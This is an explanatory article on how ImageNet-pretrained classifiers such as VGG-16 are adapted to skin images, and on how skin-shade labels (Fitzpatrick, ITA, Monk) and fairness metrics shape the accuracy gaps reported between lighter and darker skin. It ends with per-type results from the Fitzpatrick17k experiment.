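# Skin-shade disparities in image classifiers built on ImageNet-pretrained networks

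## How a pretrained network becomes a skin-image classifier

Skin-shade disparities in image classification are differences in how well a program identifies what an image shows, depending on how light or dark the skin in the image is. Researchers have studied them most closely in dermatology, where a program might name a rash or decide whether a mole is cancerous. Many of these programs began as networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs of animals, objects and scenes, and their developers then adapted them to a much smaller set of skin images. Researchers often find that accuracy differs between lighter and darker skin, but the size of the difference, and even which group has the higher accuracy, changes from test to test.

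An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image and produces a score for each class on a fixed list. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which compute these scores through a long series of simple arithmetic steps, called layers, using millions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training algorithm sets the weights by running labelled images through the network, measuring how far the scores are from the correct labels, and shifting each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this process many thousands of times.

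### ImageNet and VGG-16

ImageNet takes its categories from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. ImageNet's makers collected photographs from Flickr and search engines and used online workers to check the labels. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes this process in detail. By August 2014, ImageNet held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories. When engineers call a network "trained on ImageNet", they usually mean a smaller competition set from 2012, with 1,000 categories and about 1.28 million training images. By the count in the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), only three of those 1,000 categories are kinds of person (groom, baseball player and scuba diver), while 118 are breeds of dog.

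VGG-16 is one of the best-known networks trained on this set. Simonyan and Zisserman introduced it in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014). It has 16 layers of weights, 13 of them convolutional and three fully connected, and takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels as input. Each convolutional layer slides three-by-three filters across its input. At every position, a filter multiplies the values beneath it by its weights and adds up the results, which gives a map of where some pattern occurs. The first convolutional layer has 64 filters and the last has 512. Five pooling steps along the way each keep only the largest value in every two-by-two block, which halves the width and height of the maps, from 224 to 112, 56, 28, 14 and finally 7.

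This leaves 7 × 7 × 512 = 25,088 numbers. The first fully connected layer combines them into 4,096 values, the second turns those into another 4,096, and the third produces 1,000 scores, one for each ImageNet category. A final step, softmax, converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The network has 138 million weights. Training one network of this family took two to three weeks on four graphics processors of the time, but Simonyan and Zisserman released the trained weights publicly, so others did not have to repeat the training.

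### Replacing the head

An ImageNet network's 1,000 outputs can't diagnose eczema, but the layers before them may still help. Reusing those layers on a new task is called transfer learning. The large pretrained part, or backbone, turns an image into a list of numbers called features. A small new part, the head, turns the features into a predicted class.

This works because early layers respond to patterns that nearly all photographs share. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, noted that the first layer of almost any network trained on natural images learns filters for edges and blobs of colour, whereas the last layer is tied to the categories of its own task. To find where this change happens, they randomly split the 1,000 ImageNet categories into two halves and trained an eight-layer network on one half. They then copied its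 first few layers into a new network, held those layers fixed, and trained the rest on the other half. Copying one or two layers caused almost no loss of accuracy. Copying more lowered accuracy, partly because later layers had specialised and partly because neighbouring layers had adjusted to each other and worked less well when separated. Transfer was also less effective when one half contained man-made things and the other natural ones. Photographs of skin lesions arguably differ from ImageNet more than those two halves differ from each other.

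One of the two ways to train the adapted network is to freeze the backbone and change only the weights of the head. Groh, Harris and colleagues did this with VGG-16 in *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks Trained on Clinical Images in Dermatology* (2021). They replaced the 1,000-unit layer with a layer of 256 units, followed by an output layer with one unit for each skin condition. Between these two layers, dropout switched off 40% of the units at random during training, a common guard against memorising the training images. Only 1,074,532 of the network's 135,335,076 weights (0.8%) could change. The rest, including those in two of VGG-16's three fully connected layers, kept their ImageNet values.

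The alternative is fine-tuning, in which some or all of the backbone's weights keep changing during training on the new task, usually in smaller steps than the head's weights. Yosinski and colleagues found that this removed the drop in accuracy caused by copying later layers. Their fine-tuned networks beat networks trained only on the target half by an average of 1.6%. But fine-tuning risks overfitting, in which a network with far more weights than training images fits the peculiarities of those images and then fails on new ones. Yosinski and colleagues therefore advised freezing the backbone when the new dataset is small and the backbone is large, and fine-tuning when there is enough data.

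### Skin images and the main datasets

Dermatology datasets contain two main kinds of image. A clinical image is an ordinary photograph, and usually shows a good deal of the skin around the lesion. A dermoscopic image is a magnified view through a dermatoscope, an instrument pressed to the skin that brings out fine structure within the lesion. Five collections recur in work on skin shade:

- Fitzpatrick17k has 16,577 clinical images of 114 conditions, taken from two online atlases and labelled by Fitzpatrick type, a six-category scale from I (lightest) to VI (darkest).
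- The ISIC Archive, run by the International Skin Imaging Collaboration, is a large public store of mostly dermoscopic images, and the source of a series of yearly competitions.
- HAM10000 has 10,015 dermoscopic images of pigmented lesions, with no skin-type labels.
- DDI (Diverse Dermatology Images) is a test set of 656 clinical images, balanced across three groups of Fitzpatrick types.
- SCIN (Skin Condition Image Network) consists of photographs from volunteers who responded to advertisements in web search results.

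Few skin-image datasets label skin shade. *Skin Type Diversity in Skin Lesion Datasets* (Alipour, Burke and Courtney, 2024) reviewed 54 public collections and found only three that gave skin type: Fitzpatrick17k, DDI and PAD-UFES-20, a Brazilian set of 2,299 clinical images.

The sizes in this list explain why transfer learning became routine. Medical datasets often hold only hundreds or thousands of images (*Deep transfer learning for image classification*, 2022), and some diseases have far fewer images than others. That is very few images for training 138 million weights from scratch. *Transfusion* (Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) called ImageNet transfer a "de-facto method" for medical imaging.

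### Measuring performance

Accuracy is the share of images that a classifier gets right. It can mislead badly when one class is much more common than another, and a real result from Groh and colleagues makes a convenient example. They trained a version of their network to sort images into malignant growths, benign growths and conditions that are not growths, and tested it on 3,905 images from an atlas that they had kept out of training. Merging the last two categories gives this table:

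| | Network's answer: malignant | Network's answer: not malignant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actually malignant | 487 | 215 | 702 |
| Actually not malignant | 500 | 2,703 | 3,203 |

Accuracy is (487 + 2,703) / 3,905, or 81.7%. A program that labeled every image "not malignant" would have an accuracy of 82.0% but detect no cancer.

Sensitivity is the share of actual cases that the classifier catches, here 487 / 702 = 69.4%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it clears, here 2,703 / 3,203 = 84.4%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share correct in each class. With two classes, this is the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 76.9% for the network and 50% for the program that never finds cancer. Some dermatology papers instead use the F1 score, the harmonic mean of sensitivity and precision. Precision is the share of positive answers that are right, here 487 / 987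 = 49.3%, which gives an F1 score of 0.58. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores of all the classes.

All of these figures depend on a threshold, the score above which an image counts as malignant. Lowering it catches more cancers but raises more false alarms. AUROC does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose two malignant images score 0.9 and 0.4, and three benign ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The malignant image scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. With a threshold of 0.5, the same scores give a sensitivity of 50%, because the second malignant image scores below the threshold.

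### What pretraining is worth, and what has replaced VGG-16

Despite its popularity, ImageNet pretraining does not always help much. Raghu and colleagues tested it on retinal photographs and chest X-rays, but not on skin images, and found a benefit mainly when a large network was trained on a small dataset. With about 200,000 retinal images, ResNet-50, a large network, reached an AUROC of 0.967 from ImageNet weights and 0.964 from random ones. With 5,000 images, the scores were 0.946 and 0.922. A much smaller network gained almost nothing from pretraining even then (0.939 against 0.936). Dermatology has usually combined large networks with small datasets, so it is reasonable to expect a gain there, but measuring its size requires skin data.

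VGG-16 is now a historical baseline, and recent results on skin images are available for newer networks. Even so, Erukude, Joshi and Shamir (2024) still described VGG-16 as "very commonly used" in *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms*. Researchers now favour backbones with self-supervised pretraining, which needs no human labels. In one common method, software hides parts of an image and trains the network to predict features of the hidden parts from the rest. Some of these backbones are pretrained on general photographs. Others are dermatology foundation models, which are pretrained on very large collections of skin images and meant for reuse on many tasks. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2024) introduced one such model, PanDerm, in *A Multimodal Vision Foundation Model for Clinical Dermatology*. They pretrained it on more than 2 million images from 11 institutions, and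 in their own tests it beat ImageNet-pretrained and other rivals on nine of ten public diagnostic datasets.

PanDerm did less well in a later comparison. Sağlam, Özen and Yanikoglu (2026), in *ADAPT*, tested several backbones on eight dermatology benchmarks and averaged the macro F1. Fine-tuned PanDerm scored 0.597. SwinV2, a modern network with ordinary ImageNet pretraining, scored 0.613 fine-tuned and 0.556 frozen. (On two of the eight benchmarks, the frozen and fine-tuned scores come from different sets of images, so the difference between them is approximate.) The best result, 0.656, came from continuing the same SwinV2's pretraining, without labels, on about 121,000 images from the ISIC Archive.

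Sağlam and colleagues developed that last method themselves, and they compared all models at a moderate "Base" size, whereas Yan and colleagues had described a larger PanDerm. The ranking could change with other settings. Still, ImageNet weights remain a serious starting point in late 2026, and pretraining on skin images does not guarantee a better classifier. These averages also pool all patients, so they don't show whether any of the newer backbones performs more equally on light and dark skin.

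### Why errors on darker skin matter

Melanoma is the clearest clinical concern. It accounts for about 1% of skin cancers in the United States but most skin cancer deaths, according to the American Cancer Society's *Cancer Facts & Figures 2026* (2026). The society puts the lifetime risk at about 0.1% for Black people and 3% for White people, but doctors tend to find melanoma later in Black patients. *Melanoma Among Non-Hispanic Black Americans* (2019) reports that between 2011 and 2015, 55% of non-Hispanic Black patients had a melanoma that was still confined to its original site at diagnosis, compared with 78% of non-Hispanic White patients. The cancer had already spread to distant parts of the body in 16% of the Black patients and 5% of the White patients.

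Early detection of melanoma matters a great deal. Five-year relative survival, which excludes deaths from other causes, is 100% for localised melanoma and 34% once it has spread to distant organs, according to the US National Cancer Institute's SEER *Statistics at a Glance*. Across all stages, *Trends in Melanoma Incidence, Prevalence, Stage at Diagnosis, and Survival* reports a rate of 67.6% for non-Hispanic Black patients and 93.2% for non-Hispanic White patients.

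The review *From Excision to Immunity* attributes this difference mainly to late diagnosis, which may be too simple. If survival depended only on stage at diagnosis, SEER's survival rates for each stage would give the two groups rates of roughly 84% and 94%, a gap of 10 points, but the actual gap is about 26. This estimate is crude because the figures cover different years, but it is consistent with a finding by Wysong and colleagues, reported in Time magazine, that Black men had poorer survival even after adjustment for timing of diagnosis, location of the cancer, insurance and general health. Black patients also more often have melanoma of the palms, soles or nail beds, which has a worse outlook.

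Better image classifiers could therefore remove only part of the difference in survival. A classifier with lower sensitivity on dark skin could widen the difference by falsely reassuring patients whose cancers doctors already tend to catch late. These statistics divide people by race, and skin shade can vary widely within a race, so it is hard to tell from them how many such patients there are.

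## Labelling skin shade and calculating a gap

To compare a classifier's accuracy on light and dark skin, researchers first need to know the skin shade in each test image. Few datasets record this, so most shade labels come from people or software judging the photograph afterwards. The labelling method and the formula that combines the groups' scores into a single number can both change the size of a reported gap and sometimes its direction.

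### Fitzpatrick labels

The Fitzpatrick scale describes how skin reacts to sun, from type I, which always burns and never tans, to type VI, which never burns. According to *Seeing Skin Tone Differently*, its original purpose was to help set doses of ultraviolet light for phototherapy. It began with four types for white skin, and Thong, Joniak and Xiang (2023) note in *Beyond Skin Tone* that types for brown and darker skin were added only later. A photograph can't show whether somebody tans, so people who label images by Fitzpatrick type judge the skin's colour and guess how it reacts to sun.

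For Fitzpatrick17k, Groh and colleagues used annotators from the company Scale AI. Between two and five people judged each image. The number depended on how well they agreed and on each person's past accuracy, which the company checked against 312 images that a board-certified dermatologist had labelled. On those 312 images, the annotators matched the dermatologist this often:

| Dermatologist's label | Images | Exact match | Within one type |
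|---|---|---|---|
| I | 10 | 49% | 79% |
| II | 100 | 38% | 84% |
| III | 98 | 25% | 71% |
| IV | 47 | 26% | 71% |
| V | 44 | 34% | 85% |
| VI | 13 | 59% | 83% |

Weighted by the number of images, 33% of the labels are exact and 78% are within one type. Always answering "type III" would put 79% within one type, because 245 of the 312 images are type II, III or IV. But that answer would never be within one type for the two darkest types, whereas the annotators came within one type more than 80% of the time there. The labels therefore separate light from dark skin fairly well but neighbouring types poorly. The figures for types I and VI come from very few images, and the standard is one dermatologist's opinion of a photograph.

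Weir, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling*, had a better standard for checking labels. They recruited 64 patients, spread almost evenly over the six skin types, and a dermatologist determined each patient's type from a questionnaire about burning and tanning. Crowd workers then tried to name the type from dermoscopic images alone, and were right 55.8% of the time. Here too the ends of the scale were easiest, with 74.2% accuracy for type I and 79.6% for type VI, compared with only 36.1% for type IV.

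Software that assigns Fitzpatrick types makes similar errors. In *Skin color representation in orthopedic literature*, an AI classifier matched a dermatologist exactly on 45.7% of figures and came within one type on 90.7%. It rated skin 0.39 types too dark on average. When the types were combined into three groups, agreement beyond chance was low (a kappa of 0.22, where 1 is perfect), partly because 81% of the figures showed light skin.

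An independent audit of Fitzpatrick17k found many near-duplicate images and inconsistent Fitzpatrick labels, both of which affect any gap that researchers calculate from the dataset. *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* (2026) used the audit's list to remove duplicates, which left 11,394 of the 16,577 images. The list does not correct the labels, but the dataset includes a second set of Fitzpatrick labels from the company Centaur Labs, so researchers can at least check whether a result holds under both sets.

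### Calculating the individual typology angle

Labelling thousands of images by hand is slow, so *Estimating Skin Tone and Effects on Classification Performance in Dermatology Datasets* (Kinyanjui, Odonga and colleagues, 2019) computed a label from the pixels. It used the individual typology angle (ITA), which cosmetics and skin researchers had long measured with instruments held against the skin.

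The software first has to find healthy skin, because a dark mole or a red rash would distort the result. Kinyanjui and colleagues trained a network to outline the diseased area and kept the pixels outside it. Errors in the outline shifted the angle by an average of 0.43° on dermoscopic images and 3.57° on clinical images. For Fitzpatrick17k, Groh and colleagues used a simpler method based on fixed colour rules. A pixel counted as skin if, for example, its red value was above 95 and higher than its green and blue values.

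Next, the software converts the remaining pixels from red, green and blue into a colour system called CIELAB, which follows human vision more closely. In CIELAB, L* is lightness, from 0 (black) to 100 (white), a* runs from green to red, and b* runs from blue to yellow. Alipour, Burke and Courtney (2026), in *Limitations of ITA for Skin Type Estimation Under Uncontrolled Imaging Conditions*, set out the conversion. It passes through three intermediate values, X, Y and Z, each a weighted sum of red, green and blue. Y, for instance, is 0.2126 × red + 0.7152 × green + 0.0722 × blue. For all but the darkest pixels,

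L* = 116 × (Y/Yn)^(1/3) − 16

b* = 200 × [(Y/Yn)^(1/3) − (Z/Zn)^(1/3)]

where Yn and Zn are the values for white under the chosen light. The software then averages L* and b* over the skin pixels, usually after discarding those more than one standard deviation from the mean, and calculates

ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*) × 180/π

The last factor converts the result to degrees. Lighter skin has a higher ITA, and skin with a lightness below 50 has a negative ITA.

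The last step converts the angle into a skin type, and researchers disagree about the cut-offs. The table gives three published sets. Groh and colleagues adapted one from Kinyanjui and colleagues and fitted another to Fitzpatrick17k, choosing the values that minimised overall error. The third comes from *True to Tone?* (2026), which compares photographs of people with virtual characters made from them.

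| Type | Adapted from Kinyanjui and colleagues | Fitted by Groh and colleagues | *True to Tone?* |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | above 55° | above 40° | above 55° |
| II | 41° to 55° | 23° to 40° | 41° to 55° |
| III | 28° to 41° | 12° to 23° | 28° to 41° |
| IV | 19° to 28° | 0° to 12° | 10° to 28° |
| V | 10° to 19° | −25° to 0° | −30° to 10° |
| VI | 10° or below | −25° or below | below −30° |

If the skin in an image has an average L* of 54 and an average b* of 15, its ITA is arctan(4/15), or 14.9°. That is type V under the adapted cut-offs, type IV under the third set and type III under the fitted ones, so the same skin would count as dark in one study and medium in another.

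Lighting affects the label just as much. If a dimmer room lowered L* for the same skin from 54 to 49 and left b* unchanged, the ITA would fall to −3.8°. The patch would then be type VI under the adapted cut-offs and type V under the other two.

### How far ITA can be trusted

On Fitzpatrick17k, ITA came within one type of the human label for 53.3% of images with the adapted cut-offs and 70.4% with the fitted ones. Without the skin mask, the figures were 45.9% and 60.3%. Even the 70.4% figure is probably too high, because Groh and colleagues fitted those cut-offs to the same images on which they tested them. The adapted cut-offs did very well on type V (93.4%) and badly on type IV (40.2%), which suggests that they place many lighter images in the darkest types. Mistakes in the human labels must also cause some of the disagreement.

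Even with better masks and labels, ITA often gives the wrong Fitzpatrick type. Alipour and colleagues cut 920 patches of healthy skin by hand from PAD-UFES-20, so that no lesion, hair or ink could interfere, and compared ITA with Fitzpatrick types that dermatologists had assigned. ITA matched the dermatologists' type for 22.9% of the patches, while labelling every patch type II would have matched 51.3%. ITA also mislabelled all of the type VI patches, though there were only three.

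Tests of ITA against Fitzpatrick types may be unfair to ITA, because Fitzpatrick types describe sunburn as well as colour. Weir and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing ITA values from two sources. They first pressed a colorimeter, an instrument with its own light source, against the patients' skin. Three readings at the same site agreed almost perfectly (an intraclass correlation of 0.98, where 1 is perfect). They then calculated ITA from dermoscopic images of the same sites, and agreement with the colorimeter was only 0.00 to 0.19, depending on the lighting mode. This suggests that the formula works under controlled light but is unreliable when applied to ordinary image files.

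Benčević, Šojo and Galić (2025), in *Skin Color Measurement from Dermatoscopic Images*, measured the effect of light directly, using 10,000 computer-generated dermoscopic images. For each image they knew the exact amount of melanin, the main skin pigment, and which of 18 lighting conditions applied. With perfect masks, melanin explained 50% of the variation in ITA, and adding the lighting condition raised this to 72%. When they converted ITA to Fitzpatrick types, balanced accuracy was between 0.27 and 0.29, compared with 0.17 for guessing. A neural network trained on the same kind of synthetic image reached 0.72, but nobody knows yet whether it would do as well on real images.

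### One classifier, three fairness results

These errors matter more because studies make different ones. *Revisiting Skin Tone Fairness in Dermatological Lesion Classification* (Kalb, Kushibar and colleagues, 2023) compares four published ways of calculating ITA on the HAM10000 images, which the 2018 ISIC competition also used. The first method finds healthy skin with the segmentation network of Kinyanjui and colleagues, the second uses colour rules, and the third corrects the white balance and then separates skin from lesion by brightness. The fourth, from Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei, skips segmentation. It takes eight small patches near the edge of the image and keeps the lightest, assuming that a lesion is darker than the skin around it.

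The four methods gave clearly different spreads of skin types, even with identical cut-offs. Most images that the patch method placed in type VI were type II by the segmentation method. Every image that the segmentation method placed in type V or VI was type I by the patch method.

Part of this came from using the ordinary arctan function to calculate ITA. The formula divides by b*, which is normally positive because skin is yellowish, but bluish light can make it negative. Arctan then returns a negative angle even for a bright pixel. With L* at 70 and b* at −5, it gives −76°, which falls in the darkest type. A variant called arctan2 uses the signs of both the numerator and the denominator, and gives 104°, which falls in the lightest. When Kalb and colleagues replaced arctan with arctan2 in the patch method, about 21.6% of the images moved from a darker type to type I.

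They then trained a MobileNetV2 classifier, starting from ImageNet weights, and grouped its predictions by each set of labels. With the segmentation labels, balanced accuracy fell from type I to type IV. With the original patch labels, it was lower for types I and VI than for the types between them. With the arctan2 labels, it was lowest for type I and generally higher for darker types. A researcher could therefore have reported a bias against darker skin, both extremes or light skin from the same predictions, depending on the labels.

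Probably none of these results concerned dark skin. Only eight of the 10,015 images came out as type IV or darker under both the segmentation method and the arctan2 version of the patch method. Kalb and colleagues showed these eight to a dermatologist, who thought they were probably type III or lighter, which would make them dark photographs of light skin. Studies that report an ITA-based gap on HAM10000 may therefore be comparing well-lit images with dim ones.

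### The Monk scale and the case for hue

The Monk scale records skin shade directly instead of inferring it from how easily skin sunburns. The sociologist Ellis Monk developed it with Google. It has ten shades, from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest), and annotators pick the closest match. In the study by Weir and colleagues, two raters who examined patients in person agreed well (a kappa of 0.75). Colorimeter readings also clustered more tightly by Monk shade than by Fitzpatrick type, although the clusters overlapped heavily on both scales. Photographs again introduced errors, as raters who used white-light photographs chose shades that were, on average, 0.70 steps lighter than those chosen in person.

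In the same study, Weir and colleagues ran a melanoma classifier on benign lesions and compared its risk scores between shade groups. The scores differed more between distant Monk shades than between distant Fitzpatrick types, and average scores were higher at Monk shades 8 and 9. An audit that used only Fitzpatrick types would have understated the difference.

*Skin Tone in the Wild* (Matias, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest open benchmark for the Monk scale, with 42,313 face photographs of 3,564 people. One expert assigned a shade to every person, and two more annotators independently labelled 1,000 of them, 100 per shade. The annotators gave the same shade only 38.8% of the time but were within one step 88% of the time. Because the shades were equally common, an annotator who always chose the same shade would have been within one step for at most 30% of people. The 88% is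 therefore much stronger evidence of agreement than the 78% for Fitzpatrick17k.

Matias and colleagues also trained a network, SkinToneNet, that predicts the Monk shade from a whole face photograph, and it was within one step about 90% of the time. They kept all photographs of a person on the same side of the split between training and test images, so the network could not succeed by recognising faces. SkinToneNet could in principle label large collections cheaply. But a close-up of a mole contains no face and little background from which to judge the lighting, and the benchmark does not test such images. For human labelling, *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (2023) suggests taking the median of several annotators' answers and recruiting annotators from more than one region. A single annotator's habits could affect every label in the new benchmark.

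All of these scales run from light to dark. Thong and colleagues argue that skin also varies from red to yellow and that audits should measure both. They propose the hue angle,

h* = arctan(b* / a*)

in degrees, where values above 55° count as yellow and lower ones as red. ITA leaves out a* altogether. Take two people whose skin has an L* of 60 and a b* of 18, but an a* of 10 in one case and 18 in the other. Both have an ITA of 29°. Their hue angles are 61° and 45°, so one is on the yellow side of the line and the other on the red side. Thong and colleagues pair the hue angle with L* instead of ITA, because ITA and hue both depend on b* and would overlap.

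Thong and colleagues found that 47% of the faces in CelebAMask-HQ, which contains 30,000 celebrity photographs, were light and red, and only 6% were dark and yellow. A light-dark scale would have shown the shortage of dark skin but not the skew towards red. They found the same skew towards light, red skin in 10,000 pictures from each of two image generators trained on another face collection. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) used the hue angle to measure how varied the skin colours in generated pictures are. The case for measuring hue in dermatology is plausible but still weak. Thong and colleagues tested face images and wanted the colour that appears in the picture, whatever the light, but in a skin-disease image the redness may come from the disease.

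### Turning group scores into one number

Random errors in labelling skin shade make the measured accuracy gap smaller than the real one. Suppose a classifier is 90% accurate on light skin and 70% accurate on dark skin, the two groups are the same size, and the labeller puts a random fifth of each group in the other one. The measured accuracies will be 86% and 74%, so a true gap of 20 points will be measured as 12. Errors that depend on the photograph can create a gap. For example, if dim images get dark labels and are also harder to classify, a gap will appear even when skin shade has no effect.

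Researchers then have several formulas to choose from. The simplest is the largest group score minus the smallest:

Accuracy gap = highest group accuracy − lowest group accuracy

The score can equally be sensitivity, AUROC or balanced accuracy. The result is never negative, so it does not show which group did worse. Du, Hers and colleagues (2022), in *FairDisCo*, use a ratio instead, which they call predictive quality disparity (PQD):

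PQD = lowest group accuracy / highest group accuracy

A PQD of 1 means equal accuracy. The same gap in percentage points produces a lower PQD when accuracy is low. Groups at 95% and 90% have a gap of 5 points and a PQD of 0.95, while groups at 10% and 5% have the same gap and a PQD of 0.50.

Both formulas pool all diseases, so a common, easy condition can mask failure on a rare one. The equal-opportunity measure (EOM) of Du and colleagues treats each disease class separately. For class i and shade group g, let S(i, g) be the sensitivity for that class within that group. With M classes,

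EOM = (1/M) × the sum over all classes i of [lowest S(i, g) / highest S(i, g)]

where the lowest and highest are taken across the groups. This is closer to what a patient would care about, but it needs enough images of every disease in every group. In Du and colleagues' test set from Fitzpatrick17k, type VI had only 11 benign images and 7 malignant ones. A single extra mistake on a malignant image would change the sensitivity for that group by 14 points.

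Demographic parity compares how often the classifier gives an answer in each group, whether or not the answer is right. If R(g) is the share of images in group g that the classifier calls malignant,

Demographic parity difference = highest R(g) − lowest R(g)

Demographic parity ratio = lowest R(g) / highest R(g)

Du and colleagues average the ratio over all classes and call the result DPM. These formulas don't use the true diagnosis, so they can't measure an accuracy gap. In Fitzpatrick17k, 15.4% of type II images are malignant, against 9.6% of type V images. A classifier that made no mistakes would reproduce those shares, giving a demographic parity difference of 5.8 percentage points and a ratio of 0.62. To reach parity, a classifier would have to miss cancers in type II images or wrongly label type V images as malignant.

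All of these measures can look good when a classifier is poor for everyone. Over many images, a program that tossed a coin for each one would be 50% accurate in every group, with no gap and ratios of 1. In a real example, Du and colleagues sorted Fitzpatrick17k images into benign, malignant and non-neoplastic (not a growth) using two networks, the frozen VGG-16 design of Groh and colleagues and a ResNet-18 they fine-tuned themselves.

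| | Frozen VGG-16 | Fine-tuned ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 60.1% | 85.1% |
| Accuracy gap, six types | 14.6 points | 7.5 points |
| PQD | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| EOM | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| DPM | 0.61 | 0.47 |

Higher scores are supposed to mean greater fairness in the last three rows, so VGG-16 looks fairer by EOM and DPM but less fair by PQD and the accuracy gap. Yet the ResNet was more accurate on all six types. The DPM figures are especially hard to interpret. Based on the dataset's overall counts, a perfect classifier would have a DPM of about 0.64, close to the score of the network that misclassified 40% of images.

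Studies use so many different definitions that their results can rarely be combined. Alluhaibi (2026), in *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, reviewed 87 publications on medical AI and found five primary studies that defined their disparities clearly enough to compare, but the definitions still differed too much for Alluhaibi to calculate a combined gap.

### Why the number of groups matters

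Two studies that apply the same formula to the same predictions can report different gaps if they divide the shades differently. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Skin Color Bias in Skin Lesion Classification* (first released in June 2025), Paxton, Aslansefat and colleagues fine-tuned four ImageNet-pretrained networks to separate benign from malignant lesions, then calculated gaps with three ITA groups and again with six. For ResNet50 on BCN20000, a dermoscopic dataset, moving from three groups to six raised the accuracy gap from 8.1 to 11.2 points and the sensitivity gap from 26.0 to 35.3. Across all four networks and two datasets, the average accuracy gap rose from 10.4 to 16.6 points.

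Paxton and colleagues conclude that broad groups hide real differences within them. They prefer to treat shade as continuous, measuring the distance between each image's distribution of ITA values and a reference image's, and they also use this distance to weight images during training. Their explanation is reasonable, but a rise in the gap is weak evidence for it, because cutting each of three groups in two can't shrink the gap. Each original group's accuracy is an average of its halves' accuracies, so one half must do at least as well as the whole group and the other at least as badly.

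Chance also widens the measured gap when a test set is split into more groups. If a classifier is exactly 80% accurate for every skin shade, the true gap is zero. But if 600 test images are split into three groups of 200, each group's measured accuracy has a standard error of about 2.8 points (√(0.8 × 0.2 / 200)), and the highest will exceed the lowest by 4.8 points on average. With six groups of 100, the standard error rises to 4 points and there are more groups that could score unusually high or low, so the average gap grows to 10.1 points.

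Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that all the common summaries of disparity, including the ratio of best to worst, tend to overstate it. They simulated 5,000 people split into between 5 and 150 equal groups. The measured disparity was on average too large in every case, and the error grew with the number of groups. Bootstrapping, the usual way to express uncertainty, does not fix this. A researcher redraws the test set many times at random from its own members and recalculates the result, but each redraw adds more noise. When Lum and colleagues gave all groups the same true accuracy, the ordinary 95% bootstrap intervals for the variance between groups never included the correct value of zero in 1,000 trials.

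Their remedy is to measure the variance of the group scores and subtract the part that chance would produce:

Corrected variance = variance of the group scores − average squared standard error

In the six-group example, the measured scores have an expected variance of 16 and the squared standard error is also 16, so subtracting one from the other gives the correct value, zero. A second correction handles the noise that bootstrapping adds, and the resulting intervals contained the true value in 93% to 99.7% of trials. On real census data, an income classifier's sensitivity appeared to differ by race and by age under the ordinary method, but with both corrections the intervals included zero.

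## Accuracy by skin type in the VGG-16 experiment on Fitzpatrick17k

Groh and colleagues published the Fitzpatrick17k dataset and a set of tests in 2021, and many studies of skin shade reuse both. Groh's team trained an ImageNet-pretrained VGG-16 to recognise the dataset's 114 skin conditions and reported accuracy separately for each Fitzpatrick type. When the training images covered all six types, accuracy did not fall steadily as skin got darker. When they covered only two neighbouring types, accuracy was usually higher on the types closest to those two. The dataset later turned out to contain thousands of duplicate images, and other researchers have since repeated the tests on a cleaned version.

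### The images

The 16,577 images come from two free online atlases, DermaAmin (12,672) and Atlas Dermatologico (3,905). Groh and colleagues took each diagnosis from the atlas without knowing whether a biopsy had confirmed it. They left out 22 categories that were too broad, had poor images or covered rare inherited diseases. The remaining 114 conditions have 53 to 653 images each.

Light skin is much more common in the dataset than dark skin. Types I and II have 7,755 images, types III and IV have 6,089, and types V and VI have 2,168. The annotators could not judge the skin type in the other 565 images.

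The shortage of images of dark skin is more serious within individual diseases. All 114 conditions have images of skin types I, II and III, but 25 have no type VI images. The other 89 have about 640 type VI images in total, or roughly seven per condition, which is too few to compare accuracy on light and dark skin for each disease.

The average skin type also varies between conditions, from 1.77 for one form of basal cell carcinoma to 4.25 for pityriasis rubra pilaris, a scaly rash. Only 10 conditions have an average above 3.5, the midpoint of the scale. The accuracy figures for type I and type VI therefore cover different mixes of diseases, which could produce a gap in accuracy even if skin shade had no effect.

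### Training the network

Groh and colleagues kept the VGG-16 backbone frozen and trained only the new head, which held 0.8% of the weights. (The number of trained weights they published fits an output layer of 100 units, not 114, but the difference is only about 3,600 weights.)

Groh and colleagues weighted the random sampling of training images by the inverse of each condition's frequency, so that all conditions came up about equally often. Without the weighting, the most common condition would have come up about 12 times as often as the rarest. The weighting did not balance skin types, because a condition with mostly images of light skin still produced mostly light-skinned training examples.

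The training program also rotated images by up to 15 degrees, flipped some of them, and randomly changed their brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. Such changes make it harder for a network to memorise particular photographs. They may also have made this network rely less on skin colour, but the experiment did not include a network trained without them.

### Results with all skin types in the training set

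Groh and colleagues divided the dataset into training and test images in seven ways, four of which allowed any skin type in the training set. In one of these four, they tested the network on randomly chosen images, and in another, on 348 images that a dermatologist had judged to show the labelled disease clearly. In the other two, they trained the network on one atlas and tested it on the other. The table gives the percentage of images for which the network predicted the right condition.

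| | Random images | Verified images | Trained on DermaAmin, tested on Atlas Dermatologico | Trained on Atlas Dermatologico, tested on DermaAmin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test images | 3,826 | 348 | 3,905 | 12,672 |
| All types | 20.2% | 26.7% | 27.4% | 11.4% |
| Type I | 15.8% | 15.1% | 40.1% | 6.6% |
| Type II | 16.9% | 23.9% | 27.7% | 8.6% |
| Type III | 22.2% | 27.9% | 25.3% | 13.7% |
| Type IV | 24.1% | 30.9% | 26.2% | 17.1% |
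| Type V | 28.9% | 37.2% | 28.4% | 17.6% |
| Type VI | 15.5% | 28.2% | 25.7% | 14.9% |

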